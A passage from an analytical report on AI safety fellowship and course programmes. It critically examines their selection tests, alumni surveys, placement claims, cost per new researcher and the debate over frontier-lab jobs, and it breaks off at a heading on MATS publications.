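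| Cohort | Coding test and admission (AUC) | Coding test and mentors' ratings (correlation) | Variation in ratings explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 8% |
| Summer 2025 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 34% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 26% |

The test predicted admission, which is unsurprising because MATS used the scores in its selection and anyone caught cheating received a zero in the analysis.

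The lack of correlation between coding scores and mentors' ratings is harder to interpret, because only admitted people have ratings. If one applicant gets in with a perfect coding score and another with a mediocre one, the selectors must have seen something else in the second, perhaps a good paper, that may also help them do well. The two could then earn the same rating even if coding skill helps everybody. Admitted fellows also tend to have fairly similar scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

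So the test could still be good at keeping out people who cannot program, even if it is useless for comparing fellows. But a few more points do not seem to help selectors predict which of two strong applicants will impress a mentor. Each comparison included only 57 to 71 fellows, so any one correlation is imprecise. However, the three correlations average about −0.09, so a strong positive relationship among fellows looks unlikely.

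The analysis recommends that MATS drop the coding test or give it less weight. Giving it less weight among the top applicants seems right, but the evidence doesn't support dropping it. MATS switched to a custom test for summer 2026, so the old results may not apply to the current one. For winter 2027, it tells applicants to its empirical track that the coding assessment takes three to five hours.

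Yale EA, a student group, had the same problem with a fellowship that was not about AI. Its application scores were not predictive, and readers asked whether this was because it had accepted only the best applicants. That explanation is possible for some rounds, in which it interviewed about 40 people for 15 places, but less convincing for the spring rounds, when it admitted most applicants.

Other parts of the MATS application predicted ratings somewhat better than the coding test. They included education, a tally from a review of each applicant's background and, for the last two cohorts, reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence and publication record. According to the text, these features explained less than 25% of the variation in ratings, but in the table this is true only of the first cohort. The table's figures are probably too high, though. The analysis seems to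 have used about nine features for summer 2025, and nine features unrelated to the ratings would explain about 14% of the variation among 67 people by chance. No feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts.

### How much can a rating reveal?

If mentors' ratings are noisy, even a perfect selector could not predict them well. MATS mentors score fellows on skill in their area, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* (2026) finds that a single overall factor explains 60% to 69% of the variation in the four scores. The analysis calls this a halo effect, meaning that a mentor's general impression of a fellow affects every score. Fellows who are good at research might also know more about AI safety, and the scores can't be used to tell which explanation is right, but either way the four scores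 contain little more information than one.

Mentors' ratings also correlate weakly with the grades reviewers give fellows' research plans. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in the three cohorts. Reviewers may value different things from mentors, or the plans may be a poor guide to ability. In summer 2023, some scholars neglected their plans because they already had funding, and some mentors encouraged them to work on their research instead.

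Most of the ratings also fall within a narrow part of the scale. In MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* (2026), the average rating is between 7.16 and 7.52 in each of four cohorts, and the middle half of the ratings in each cohort spans less than two points. If one mentor scores a point higher than another, the same fellow could easily go from below average to well above it.

This also makes it hard to tell whether a new selection process has worked. MATS added some central review of applications for winter 2025–26, and the share of fellows rated 8 or higher rose from 25% to 40%. The text, however, gives a range of 25% to 35% for all four cohorts and reports no clear jump in quality. The rise is larger than chance would usually produce in groups of about 100, but the fellows also had different mentors, who may have rated them more generously.

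In the automated scoring for the summer 2026 round, research skills made up 50% of an empirical applicant's score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (2026) finds that this score predicted which applicants mentors would rank, with an AUC of 0.82 across the whole pool and 0.68 among those who reached the last stage. Mentors had not yet rated the fellows, but 87 applicants had taken a take-home test designed by Anthropic, and their application scores had almost no correlation with their test results (0.05). All 87 had passed the earlier stages, so this comparison has the same weakness as the coding test comparison.

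### Earlier courses and earlier applications

MATS asked its summer 2026 applicants how they had already engaged with AI safety or security, such as through a structured course or a research programme. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026) found that the number of kinds of engagement barely predicted whether any mentor would rank an applicant (AUC 0.525). The length of an applicant's involvement was a slightly better predictor (0.597). The best was how closely an applicant's ordering of risks from AI matched a reference order (0.646). Mentors ranked 15.1% of the fifth of applicants who matched it most closely, compared with 3.8% of the fifth who matched it least.

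This is evidence against collecting programmes in the hope of impressing a fellowship, and it fits Woodside's finding that students who had already taken a safety reading group did no better in ML Safety Scholars. It does not show that courses are useless. A weekend programme and a year of research could each count as one kind of engagement, and a fault in the form made the details of what people had done unreliable. Some strong candidates may also have skipped the courses because they didn't need them.

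MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of the 567 returning applicants and 6.2% of the first-timers. Among empirical applicants who reached the last stage, the figures were 25.9% and 14.6%. Some returning applicants had probably improved since their last attempt or learned to write a better application. People who came close the first time may also have been more likely to reapply than those who fell far short. The form asked only whether someone had applied before, so MATS can't tell how much a rejected applicant gains from another year of preparation.

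## What programmes report about their alumni

Programmes stop collecting ratings when they end, but it can take another year or two to find out whether participants went to work in the field. A few programmes have later checked on their alumni and explained how they did it. Others give a single percentage on a recruitment page.

### BlueDot's 2022 course, two years later

The most informative of these studies is BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, which covers the alignment course that BlueDot's team ran in 2022, while still at EA Cambridge. The organisers offered places to 342 of the 450 applicants. The study compares what those 342 people were doing when they applied with what they were doing in early 2024.

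The applicants had sent in a CV or LinkedIn profile and described their experience and career plans. BlueDot judged from these that 18 of the 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety. Two years later, staff searched each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety. They also sent a survey in January 2024. They counted 123 people working more or less full-time on AI safety, 105 more than at the start. BlueDot gives the new share as 37%, but 123 out of 342 is 36%.

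BlueDot looked everybody up, so its results didn't depend on who replied to an email. The search probably missed a few people who had left no trace online. BlueDot's own staff decided what counted as AI safety work, and they didn't break the 123 down by type of job, so outsiders can't tell how many do alignment research rather than policy work or running programmes.

The 342 are also people who were offered a place, whether or not they took the course. BlueDot had almost no attendance records in 2022, so some of the people it calls graduates may have attended one session or none. Including no-shows makes a rate of 36% harder to reach, which is to BlueDot's credit, but any no-shows who now work in AI safety owe little to the course.

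During those two years, OpenAI released ChatGPT (in November 2022) and AI safety became a much bigger field. BlueDot doesn't claim that the course caused all 105 careers. It grouped the 105 people by the plans they gave when they applied. Eighty-five already wanted to work in AI safety and had a rough idea of how to get there. Based on their survey answers, BlueDot thinks the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better work in them. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. In the body of the study, BlueDot believes that "most of the 20" would not be working in AI safety without the course, but in the conclusion it counts all 20.

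These 20 alumni are the best evidence in the study because BlueDot had a written record of their plans from before the course. BlueDot still had to guess what they would have done without the course. All of them were already interested enough in alignment to apply, so some might have changed their plans anyway.

### What the course cost per career

At £440 a student, 342 places cost about £150,000. The cost per career depends on which careers one counts.

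| People counted | Number | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone added between 2022 and 2024 | 105 | about £1,400 |
| All newcomers who had other plans or none | 20 | about £7,500 |
| A bare majority of those newcomers | 11 | about £13,700 |

The lowest figure would be right only if none of the 105 would have entered the field without the course, and BlueDot itself doesn't believe that. The two higher figures leave out any benefit from speeding up the other 85 people. BlueDot doesn't estimate how much time they gained. Three months each would come to about 21 years of extra work, and a year each to 85 years. The 20 newcomers could have worked at most 40 years between them by early 2024, so in the short run speeding up many people might matter as much as redirecting a few. Over a longer period redirecting people matters more, since someone who changes career may stay for decades.

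All of these figures leave out participants' unpaid time and what other programmes spent on them. Many of the 105 probably went on to a bootcamp or a fellowship, and MATS paid each fellow $15,000 in stipend alone for 12 weeks in summer 2026. BlueDot also doesn't explain what the £440 covers. In 2022, two staff members spent two weeks assessing applications, and one worked full-time for another three months on logistics.

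Even so, the course looks cheap. If BlueDot is wrong about three-quarters of the newcomers and the course redirected only five people, each cost about £30,000, which is less than Anthropic now pays one fellow in stipends over four months.

BlueDot considers its current courses much better than the 2022 one. It now trains its facilitators, who each lead several groups, and it breaks up groups with poor attendance so that keen participants end up together. It expects these courses to affect careers more, but it doesn't seem to have repeated the study for a later cohort.

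### The 85 MATS alumni who didn't reply

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two replied, which MATS reports as a 46% response rate, implying about 157 alumni in total. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on AI control, which studies how to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, bringing the total to 78%, or 56 people.

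The outcomes of the 85 or so alumni who did not respond could change the result considerably. If the response rate is *r* and a share *p* of respondents report some outcome, the share among all alumni is between *rp*, if no non-respondent had the outcome, and *rp* + (1 − *r*), if every non-respondent had it. With *r* at 46% and *p* at 78%, the limits are 36% and 90%.

The true share is unlikely to be at either limit. People who have left alignment research are probably less interested in answering a survey about it, so the true share was probably below 78%. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to be doing alignment research, the true share would be 57%. Some successful alumni are presumably too busy to fill in forms, which would raise the share. MATS recognised the problem and wrote that it was separately looking up where each alumnus worked, since that information is usually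 public.

The figures also depend on what counts as working in the field. Independent research can mean a well-funded project, or something to do while looking for a job. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years and had found short-term grants too stressful to live on. Another had a postdoctoral job on unrelated topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. Excluding independent researchers lowers the limits for all alumni to 22% and 76%.

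Since leaving MATS, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% accepted an offer, which is at most 25 people, or about a third of the respondents. Asked how MATS had helped with these applications, 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills, 38% said it had given them credentials an employer could recognise, and 8% said it had made no difference.

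MATS originally reported that 7% of respondents worked on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful), but later corrected this to 1.4%, or one person. The first count included two people who had not completed MATS in the period and two who had replied too late for the other statistics. Including the two late replies would give 4.1%, but MATS thinks this would be misleading because it had left out other late replies. Rare outcomes are hard to measure with so few respondents.

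Of the respondents, 30% said they would have attended MATS without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programmes, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) argues that people this motivated would most likely have entered alignment research anyway. That may be true, but their willingness to go without the stipend is weak evidence for it, because they might have valued MATS for mentors and colleagues they couldn't find anywhere else.

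Among MATS alumni who responded, 82% called their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. The mentors who helped least were generally short of time or new to mentoring. Through MATS, 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator, but 15% had made none of the kinds of useful connection MATS asked about. After four career fairs, 39% still wanted job recommendations.

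MATS also asked whether it had harmed anybody's career. Many respondents said no. One found the experience slightly negative overall because it left them feeling they had no place in the AI safety community. Another thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, and a third had strained relations with a PhD supervisor by taking time off for MATS. One respondent now expected to go into technical research because of MATS but wasn't sure this was an improvement. Alumni with such complaints were probably less likely to reply than satisfied ones, so the survey shows that these harms occur but not how often.

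### Later MATS cohorts

MATS published employment figures for the cohort that stayed on for its spring 2024 extension. About five months after the extension, 61% of the 36 scholars were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety work. Only two were employed at technical safety organisations. A third were independent researchers, 22% were studying for a PhD, and 17% had found no job. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most capable models, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had done so.

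Five months may be too soon to judge. Ryan Kidd of MATS, commenting on Thomas-Walters's audit, wrote that its most valuable results, including senior jobs and new organisations, usually take 6 to 18 months. But the figures also show that a phrase like "working full-time on AI safety" can cover a student, a researcher living on a grant and a salaried employee.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. The results appear on the same unsigned website as the analysis of its coding test. MATS counted 446 fellows soon afterwards, so the response rate was probably around 28%. At that rate, the share of all alumni with a given outcome could vary by 72 percentage points, depending on how many of the nonrespondents had that outcome.

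*Where do MATS alumni go?*, the analysis on MATS's site, groups 106 of the respondents by their latest cohort. The table below combines each main programme with its extension.

| Latest cohort | Respondents | At an AI safety organisation | At a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 10 | 90% | 80% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 10 | 90% | 70% |
| Summer 2024 | 23 | 100% | 78% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 30 | 93% | 73% |
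| Summer 2025 | 33 | 97% | 94% |

These percentages are hard to believe. They imply that 101 of the 106 are at a safety organisation and 86 are at a frontier lab, so at least 81 must be at both. Someone on a safety team at Anthropic might tick both boxes. But the summer 2025 fellows were still at MATS or had barely finished when the survey went out, so 31 of the 33 can't all have been working for frontier labs. Some may have named their mentor's employer, or whoever processed the answers may have misread a field. The accompanying text gives the share at safety organisations as "50–80%+", which is more plausible but doesn't match the table. Until MATS publishes the raw answers, neither column is safe to quote as a placement rate.

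When asked what had helped, 32 respondents named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor and 13 individual support from MATS staff. The text describes connections and CVs as dominant, but skills come first in the table, as they did in 2024. The text's description fits better if CVs, connections and references are grouped, since together they got 75 mentions.

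The difference matters because better skills let someone do work they couldn't do before, whereas a strong CV or a reference mostly helps one applicant get a job ahead of another. That can still be useful if it helps employers find the better applicant. Alumni may not be good judges of which helped them, though, because they seldom hear why an employer chose them.

In its advertisement for summer 2026, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni now work "directly in AI safety/security". This is close to the 78% from 2024, but that figure covered only alignment and control research, and only people who answered the survey. The new figure also includes security and probably much else, and MATS doesn't explain in the advertisement how it was calculated. If MATS looked up all 446 fellows, as it had said it would, the figure would be much better evidence than either survey.

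Kidd commented under Thomas-Walters's audit that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis, and in the meantime cited the 2024 survey, whose respondents had all finished the programme by the end of summer 2023. No updated analysis seems to have appeared yet, so the best-documented MATS results date from when the programme had 60 scholars a round. It has since grown to about 120.

### ML4Good's bootcamps

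ML4Good runs free residential bootcamps in AI safety, mostly in Europe, for about 20 people at a time. They last eight days, compared with ARENA's five weeks, and cover less programming and more of the general arguments. ML4Good (2026) reports that some alumni have gone on to the British government's AI safety institute, the European Commission, MATS and elsewhere, but not how many.

Thomas-Walters's audit prompted ML4Good to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. Someone from ML4Good commented under the audit that the assessment includes the survey's response rate, an attempt to estimate outcomes for alumni who didn't respond, the full cost per outcome, and the main weaknesses of the method. ML4Good decided which outcomes to count before it sent out the survey, which makes it harder to pick whichever measure turns out best, though the bootcamps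 had already taken place. The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to add one for its next cohort.

Carolina Oliveira, then at ML4Good, told Gergő Gaspar in an interview that a bootcamp cost about €30,000 on average, or €1,500 per participant, with staff as the largest expense. To match BlueDot's £7,500 per redirected person, ML4Good would need to redirect three or four people in every group of 20. That seems possible for a week of full-time teaching, but the average may leave out central costs such as the salaries of ML4Good's two full-time employees.

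Oliveira also told Gaspar that ML4Good's founder had tried hackathons, talks, online courses and a bootcamp in 2022, and that the bootcamp had produced the most full-time commitments to AI safety for its cost. Oliveira gave no numbers for this comparison.

Any placement rate ML4Good reports will depend heavily on how it selects participants. It gets 130 to 150 applications for a typical bootcamp, interviews about 40 people and takes 20. The interviewers care more about applicants' motivation and plans than about their technical background. ML4Good does ask everyone to agree in advance to answer its follow-up surveys, which should keep the response rate up.

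A placement rate also counts every alumnus equally. A commenter who has rated hundreds of applicants, some of them for ML4Good, gave what they called a rough estimate that the best three participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. If that is right, a programme that places three outstanding people could achieve more than one that places ten ordinary ones.

### Percentages on recruitment pages

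LASR Labs, a research programme in London, makes the highest placement claim, telling prospective applicants that 90% of its alumni "have gone on to work in AI safety/security". Thomas-Walters found the figure only in recruitment posts, with no report to support it. The wording would include somebody who took a six-month contract in AI safety and then left the field. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people a round, so if the 90% covers only a few rounds, a handful of alumni could change it substantially.

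In an appeal for donations, the Talos Fellowship claimed success for 58 of its 83 alumni (70%). The other 25 are unaccounted for or doing something else. Talos prepares people for careers in AI policy, so its figure has little bearing on the supply of alignment researchers.

BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". It doesn't define an impactful role, and it also teaches biosecurity, so the roles need not involve AI. It also isn't clear who counts as a graduate. If the rate applied to all of its 10,000 or more alumni, at least 2,500 would have found such roles, which is hard to reconcile with BlueDot's estimate of a few thousand people in the whole field. The 25% therefore probably describes a smaller or more recent group, or BlueDot defines impactful roles broadly. BlueDot also gives grants of $20,000 to $200,000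 to people who leave their jobs to enter the field, and doesn't say whether it counts the recipients in the 25%.

The fall from 36% for the 2022 course to 25% doesn't mean the courses have got worse, because BlueDot followed the 2022 participants for about two years and included those who already worked in AI safety when they applied.

Anthropic makes the narrowest claim, that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. Its staff could easily verify this without a survey, since they can check whom the company has hired. Anthropic says that "many more" work on safety at other organisations, so the total placement rate must be higher than 35%, but it gives no number. It also doesn't date the figure or say which cohorts it covers. More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, and the newest of them have had little time to be hired.

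Anthropic picks the fellows, watches them work for four months and then chooses which of them to employ, so the fellowship is partly a long job interview. The 35% hiring rate depends on how many people Anthropic wants to hire as well as on how good the fellows are, so it could fall even if the training stayed just as good.

Some fellowships name alumni instead of publishing a placement rate. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* page lists 27 of the programme's 200 or more fellows with their employers, including the British government's AI security institute and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. ERA presents them as a selection, so readers can't use the list to estimate even a rough placement rate. It does show that ERA fellows can get such jobs, and anybody can check the names. Some entries are out of date. The list has Claire Dennis, a 2023 fellow, at the Centre for the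 Governance of AI, while a profile higher up the same page has Dennis working on AI governance at Microsoft.

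## Careers traced by people outside the programmes

ERA chose which alumni to name on its page, so finding out what became of the others requires looking them up. People outside the programmes have traced alumni of these programmes at least twice. Arb Research, a consulting firm, traced AI Safety Camp alumni, mostly through their publications. Christopher Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships.

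### How Arb counted new researchers

Arb Research, which published its assessment of AI Safety Camp in 2024, was only partly independent of the camp. The camp commissioned the work, and Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both been participants. They left the investigation to Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp. But Yagudin is listed as second author, and Arb invited both directors and the camp's organisers to comment before publication.

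Holton started with a survey, which got 24 replies from about 249 past participants. Four respondents said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research. Another eight said they were already heading that way and the camp had given them a nudge. Four out of 24 is 17%, which Holton thought was too high because people with strong opinions are more likely to reply. If the camp made no difference to anybody who didn't reply, the share is 1.6%.

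Elsewhere Arb says five people called the camp pivotal, and describes one of them, Arb co-founder Leech, as typical of the researchers the camp produces.

For its main estimate, Arb researched the careers of 101 people from camps 4 to 6 instead of relying on the survey. These were the first three camps to run online. They had similar formats, and their participants had had time to publish. Twenty-one people had published nothing on AI before the camp but at least one thing afterwards, not counting their camp project or anything that grew out of it. Arb then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, since they might well have published anyway. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had "plausibly changed their career trajectory" because of the camp.

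From this Holton estimated, with 70% confidence, that 5% to 10% of participants in a similar camp would become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. Sampling error alone gives a 70% range of roughly 5% to 11% for eight people out of 101, so the estimate barely allows for the possibility that Arb misjudged some of the eight.

It could easily have done so. Someone with no research record may still have firm plans, and everyone in the sample had already volunteered to spend months on an AI safety project. Holton acknowledged that some participants may not have needed the camp.

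Arb's method also makes errors in the other direction. It would miss an experienced AI researcher whom the camp persuaded to switch to safety, anybody whose employer doesn't publish, and people who built a career on their camp project. One participant in camp 6 later wrote that the project they started there was "basically still continuing" at Apollo Research, and that without the camp they might never have become a safety researcher. Arb would not have counted this person if their only later papers came out of that project.

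Arb named some of its examples. It thought Fabien Roger, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research, was representative of the eight, and that Alex Mallen, then at the research group EleutherAI, had achieved the most. It judged that the camp had probably played a smaller part in Michael Pokorny's move from software engineering at Google to a safety team at OpenAI.

BlueDot's study of its 2022 course found a similar rate. The 20 newcomers who had other plans, or no plans, made up 5.8% of the people offered a place. BlueDot counted people working on AI safety, while Arb counted people who had published. Still, both rates suggest that an introductory programme redirects roughly one participant in 15, if the organisers' or evaluators' guesses about what those people would have done otherwise are right.

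### The cost of a new researcher

Arb estimated the cost per researcher by assuming 100 participants a year and using the organisers' proposed budgets for future camps, which ranged from $60,000 to $300,000.

| Annual budget | If 5% become researchers | If 10% do |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

Arb's headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 uses the two middle figures and leaves out the best and worst cases. At the 7.9% success rate Arb observed, the range would be about $7,600 to $38,000. Both ranges apply the success rate of past camps to the costs of camps that had not yet happened. Arb thought the result compared well with grants for independent study, which cost an average of $53,000 a year.

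Arb's figures, like BlueDot's, leave out what other programmes spent on the same people. One alumnus commented that they got their start at the camp, took AGI Safety Fundamentals alongside it, did two rounds of MATS and then lived on funding for independent research. The camp probably cost the least of these.

The value of a new researcher is even less certain than the cost. A commenter pointed Holton to a model that compares field-building programmes by the years of research they produce, adjusted for quality. Holton first assumed that each new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten good years of work, which comes to 333 years per million dollars. But the model discounts future work by 20% a year, which cuts ten years to about 4.5. Holton also assumed that only half of the new people would become scientists and ignored what the engineers would contribute, which reduced the figure to about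 75. A three-year delay before people start useful work would halve it again, bringing the total fall to almost 90% without any change in the evidence about the camp.

A camp's value to its funder also depends on who pays these researchers afterwards. If a company or a government employs them, the charity that funded the camp gets their later work for free. If the same charity has to support them, it must drop another project, which one commenter pointed out would be the weakest it had planned to fund. Arb couldn't tell whether the field was more short of researchers or money. Holton guessed that training new people was the better use of funds, but new researchers won't help much if nobody can afford to employ them.

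### Objections to the assessment

The camp was short of money, and its organisers quoted the $12,000 to $30,000 figure in an appeal for donations. Several people then argued about whether to believe it.

One critic said that Arb should have estimated the total value of recent alumni's work instead of counting alumni, because a few researchers produce most of the valuable work. One of the organisers agreed that this was important and said that the camp had some very successful alumni. The organiser was less certain how much the camp had contributed to their success, and had asked Arb to interview them for a second report.

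The career of Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, shows why it is hard to credit a programme for what its alumni do later. AI Safety Camp's organiser gave Hobbhahn as an example of an alumnus with many publications. But Hobbhahn told a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, that the most important influences were encouragement from other people, personal grants, start-up funding and MATS. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) quotes the full answer, which doesn't mention AI Safety Camp. The camp may still have helped, but an evaluator who gave it full credit for Hobbhahn's career would be badly wrong. Because so much of the value comes from a few people, one such mistake could change the result more than all the other participants combined.

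The camp 6 participant, who had donated €5,000 to the camp, agreed that Arb's measure was not great but defended its conclusion. In the donor's view, Arb had mostly asked alumni what they thought of the camp and what they were doing now, and had found that many liked it and now worked in the field. This describes the survey fairly but leaves out the publication search. The donor added that colleagues who had been to a camp praised it, and that about four of the six people on the donor's research team had attended one. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the field was small and the camp was one of the few ways in, so keen people would have attended even if it changed nothing for them.

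Others doubted that any firm would publish bad news about a client. One thought people were "very rarely capable" of strong public criticism of whoever was paying them, even for a single job, because they expect to meet again. The organisers said they had asked for an honest evaluation and had not tried to influence it. But Remmelt Ellen, who runs the camp with Linsefors, agreed that readers should treat the report with some scepticism.

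I think a different objection matters most to a donor: the later camps may not be as good as the ones Arb traced.

An evaluator for the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for this kind of work, judged the project leaders lined up for the 2023 camp to be much weaker than those in earlier years. The evaluator was happy with the fund's past grants to the camp but recommended against a new one. The donor had looked briefly at the next camp's projects and thought them no worse than those in camp 6, even though established mentors had proposed the camp 6 projects. Neither had results to judge by, and Arb's data can't be used to check either judgment because they stop at camp 6.

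### Clay's 647 profiles

No client commissioned Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go*, which covers 647 current fellows and alumni of nine programmes that Clay considered advanced enough to lead straight to a job. Later writers disagree about when it came out. It was probably late 2025, because Clay built the dataset during a summer project and a comment under the post cites MATS's count of 446 alumni. It was certainly public by February 2026.

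Clay wanted to know how many people had done more than one fellowship. Several of the nine programmes in the dataset prepare people for policy work, and Tarbell trains journalists, so the dataset covers AI safety broadly rather than alignment research alone.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another | Did one before | Did one after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 20.6% | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 20.3% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
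| ERA | 84 | 29.8% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 25.4% | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 32.3% | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 21.2% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBS | 31 | 25.8% | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| All | 647 | 21.5% | 12.4% | 11.1% |

ERA's fellows were about twice as likely to do another fellowship afterwards as to have done one before, while the reverse was true at MATS. Clay concluded that ERA often leads to other fellowships, which was surprising because ERA is about as competitive as most of them. The ERA percentages come from only eight and 17 people, but one reader who had applied to several fellowships agreed that MATS and GovAI expected more experience than ERA did.

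Clay thought it inefficient that 11.1% went on to another fellowship. Other readers disagreed. One compared it to students doing several internships before graduating, and another pointed out that some people need six months to change careers and others need three. A third wondered whether some fellows came back mainly for the money and would be better served by a grant. The true share is probably higher, because some people in the dataset were still in their first fellowship.

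The most common direct moves were between MATS and SPAR and between GovAI and ERA, with 13 people moving in either direction between each pair. Nine people moved between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. Among the governance programmes, nine moved between GovAI and IAPS, and seven between GovAI and Talos. Fewer people moved between technical and governance programmes, with six moving between MATS and ERA and four between MATS and Talos.

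These counts are hard to reconcile with the table. Only four of the 12 IAPS fellows had done any other fellowship, yet Clay found nine links between IAPS and GovAI. Perhaps some came from GovAI fellows who mentioned IAPS but were missing from the IAPS list. The links can probably show which programmes are close to each other, but not what share of fellows moved between them.

Only 15.1% of the MATS fellows listed an earlier programme on LinkedIn. The share should be much higher if most people moved through the pipeline one stage at a time. Some of the gap must come from incomplete profiles, since Clay expected people to leave off less prestigious programmes. But a lot of fellows would have to have done this for the true share to be a majority, so many probably came from outside the usual sequence.

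### How many stayed in the field?

Clay also estimated that about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Clay extracted the data with AI tools, had no formal definition of an AI safety job, and admitted to "eyeballing it a bit". One reader was very surprised that the share was so high. Clay found MATS's similar figure somewhat reassuring, but agreed that it would be odd if all nine fellowships had a share as high as MATS's.

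LinkedIn also leaves out many alumni. Clay guessed that the profiles covered between a third and a half, and the 218 from MATS are 49% of the 446 alumni that MATS counted. If the profiles cover half of all alumni and 80% of the alumni covered are still in the field, the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. If they cover a third, it could be from 27% to 93%. A commenter suggested that people who had left AI safety might drop MATS from their profile because new employers wouldn't recognise it, which would make the 80% figure too high. The same commenter thought some senior people might also remove it to avoid unwanted messages, but less often.

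Another reader asked how many alumni worked for the frontier labs, "the ones creating the risks", and in which roles. Clay's estimate from the summer was 4.5%, or around 30 people, excluding those explicitly on safety teams. This was as rough as the 80%, and it might include people working on security, policy or recruitment rather than capabilities.

### Is a job at a frontier lab a success?

People in the field disagree about whether jobs at frontier labs are a good outcome. MATS, in its report on its spring 2024 extension, treated joining a frontier lab as a success for scholars who wanted to. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* includes people on safety teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI among its examples of successful careers. But it also says that many new recruits to organisations such as Anthropic's safety teams could do more good by starting programmes that bring in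 others. A commenter went further, hoping that recent recruitment would produce few new lab employees and calling that outcome "a plus not a minus".

The labs have the most capable models, and some safety work is hard to do anywhere else. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving a funder to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. Only Anthropic can decide what goes into the document that sets out how Claude should behave, although outsiders can criticise it.

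*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes safety researchers at the labs who feel trapped. They fear that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they carry on.

Some defenders of MATS argue that a programme can help safety even if half its alumni go into capabilities research. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme added 500 people to each group, the ratio would fall from 10:1 to 7:1. Someone at MATS has put the actual ratio among its alumni at eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. That implies a larger share in capabilities than the 2024 survey, which found only one respondent working there, though the two figures may cover different alumni.

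The argument depends on safety work and capabilities work being separate. A critic replied that methods for making today's models reliable can also speed up the development of stronger ones, without solving the harder problem of controlling a system much smarter than people. If so, someone on a safety team could be adding to the danger, and a count of job titles would not show it.

The dispute became much more public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Researchers had left labs with similar warnings before, but this time important staff who were still at Anthropic publicly agreed that the companies might be racing towards catastrophe, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. So people who stay at a lab don't necessarily think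 the risk is small.

Two weeks before writing, Benton left Anthropic for METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. Benton argues that competition pushes every lab to spend too little on safety, and that governments won't restrain the labs while nobody outside can see what the labs are doing. On this view, a safety researcher may be more useful checking the labs from outside, though Benton doesn't ask everyone else to leave.

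In an open letter of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) argues that the labs' safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He has an interest in the outcome, because LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, is hiring, though that doesn't make him wrong.

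Fellowships turn away most applicants, so a lab could probably replace a junior safety researcher quite easily. A junior researcher who left the lab would then do little to slow it down, and one who stayed would do less good than they might think. Experienced researchers are harder to replace, so their choice to stay or leave matters more.

A placement rate doesn't show any of this. Someone who moves from Anthropic's safety team to METR works in AI safety before and after, so the rate stays the same, even though Bengio would count the move as an improvement. Anthropic reports that over 35% of its fellows later joined the company, which is a good result to people who want strong safety teams inside the labs and a bad one to those who agree with Bengio. Clay shares the raw dataset with people who explain why they want it. Somebody could use it to list each person's employer, team and role,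 which would let readers on either side count the successes for themselves.

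## Papers, citations and new organisations

Papers are better evidence of what alumni have found out than job records, which only show where alumni work. Anybody can also check that a paper exists. MATS has the fullest figures because it tracks what its alumni publish.

### Publications by MATS cohort

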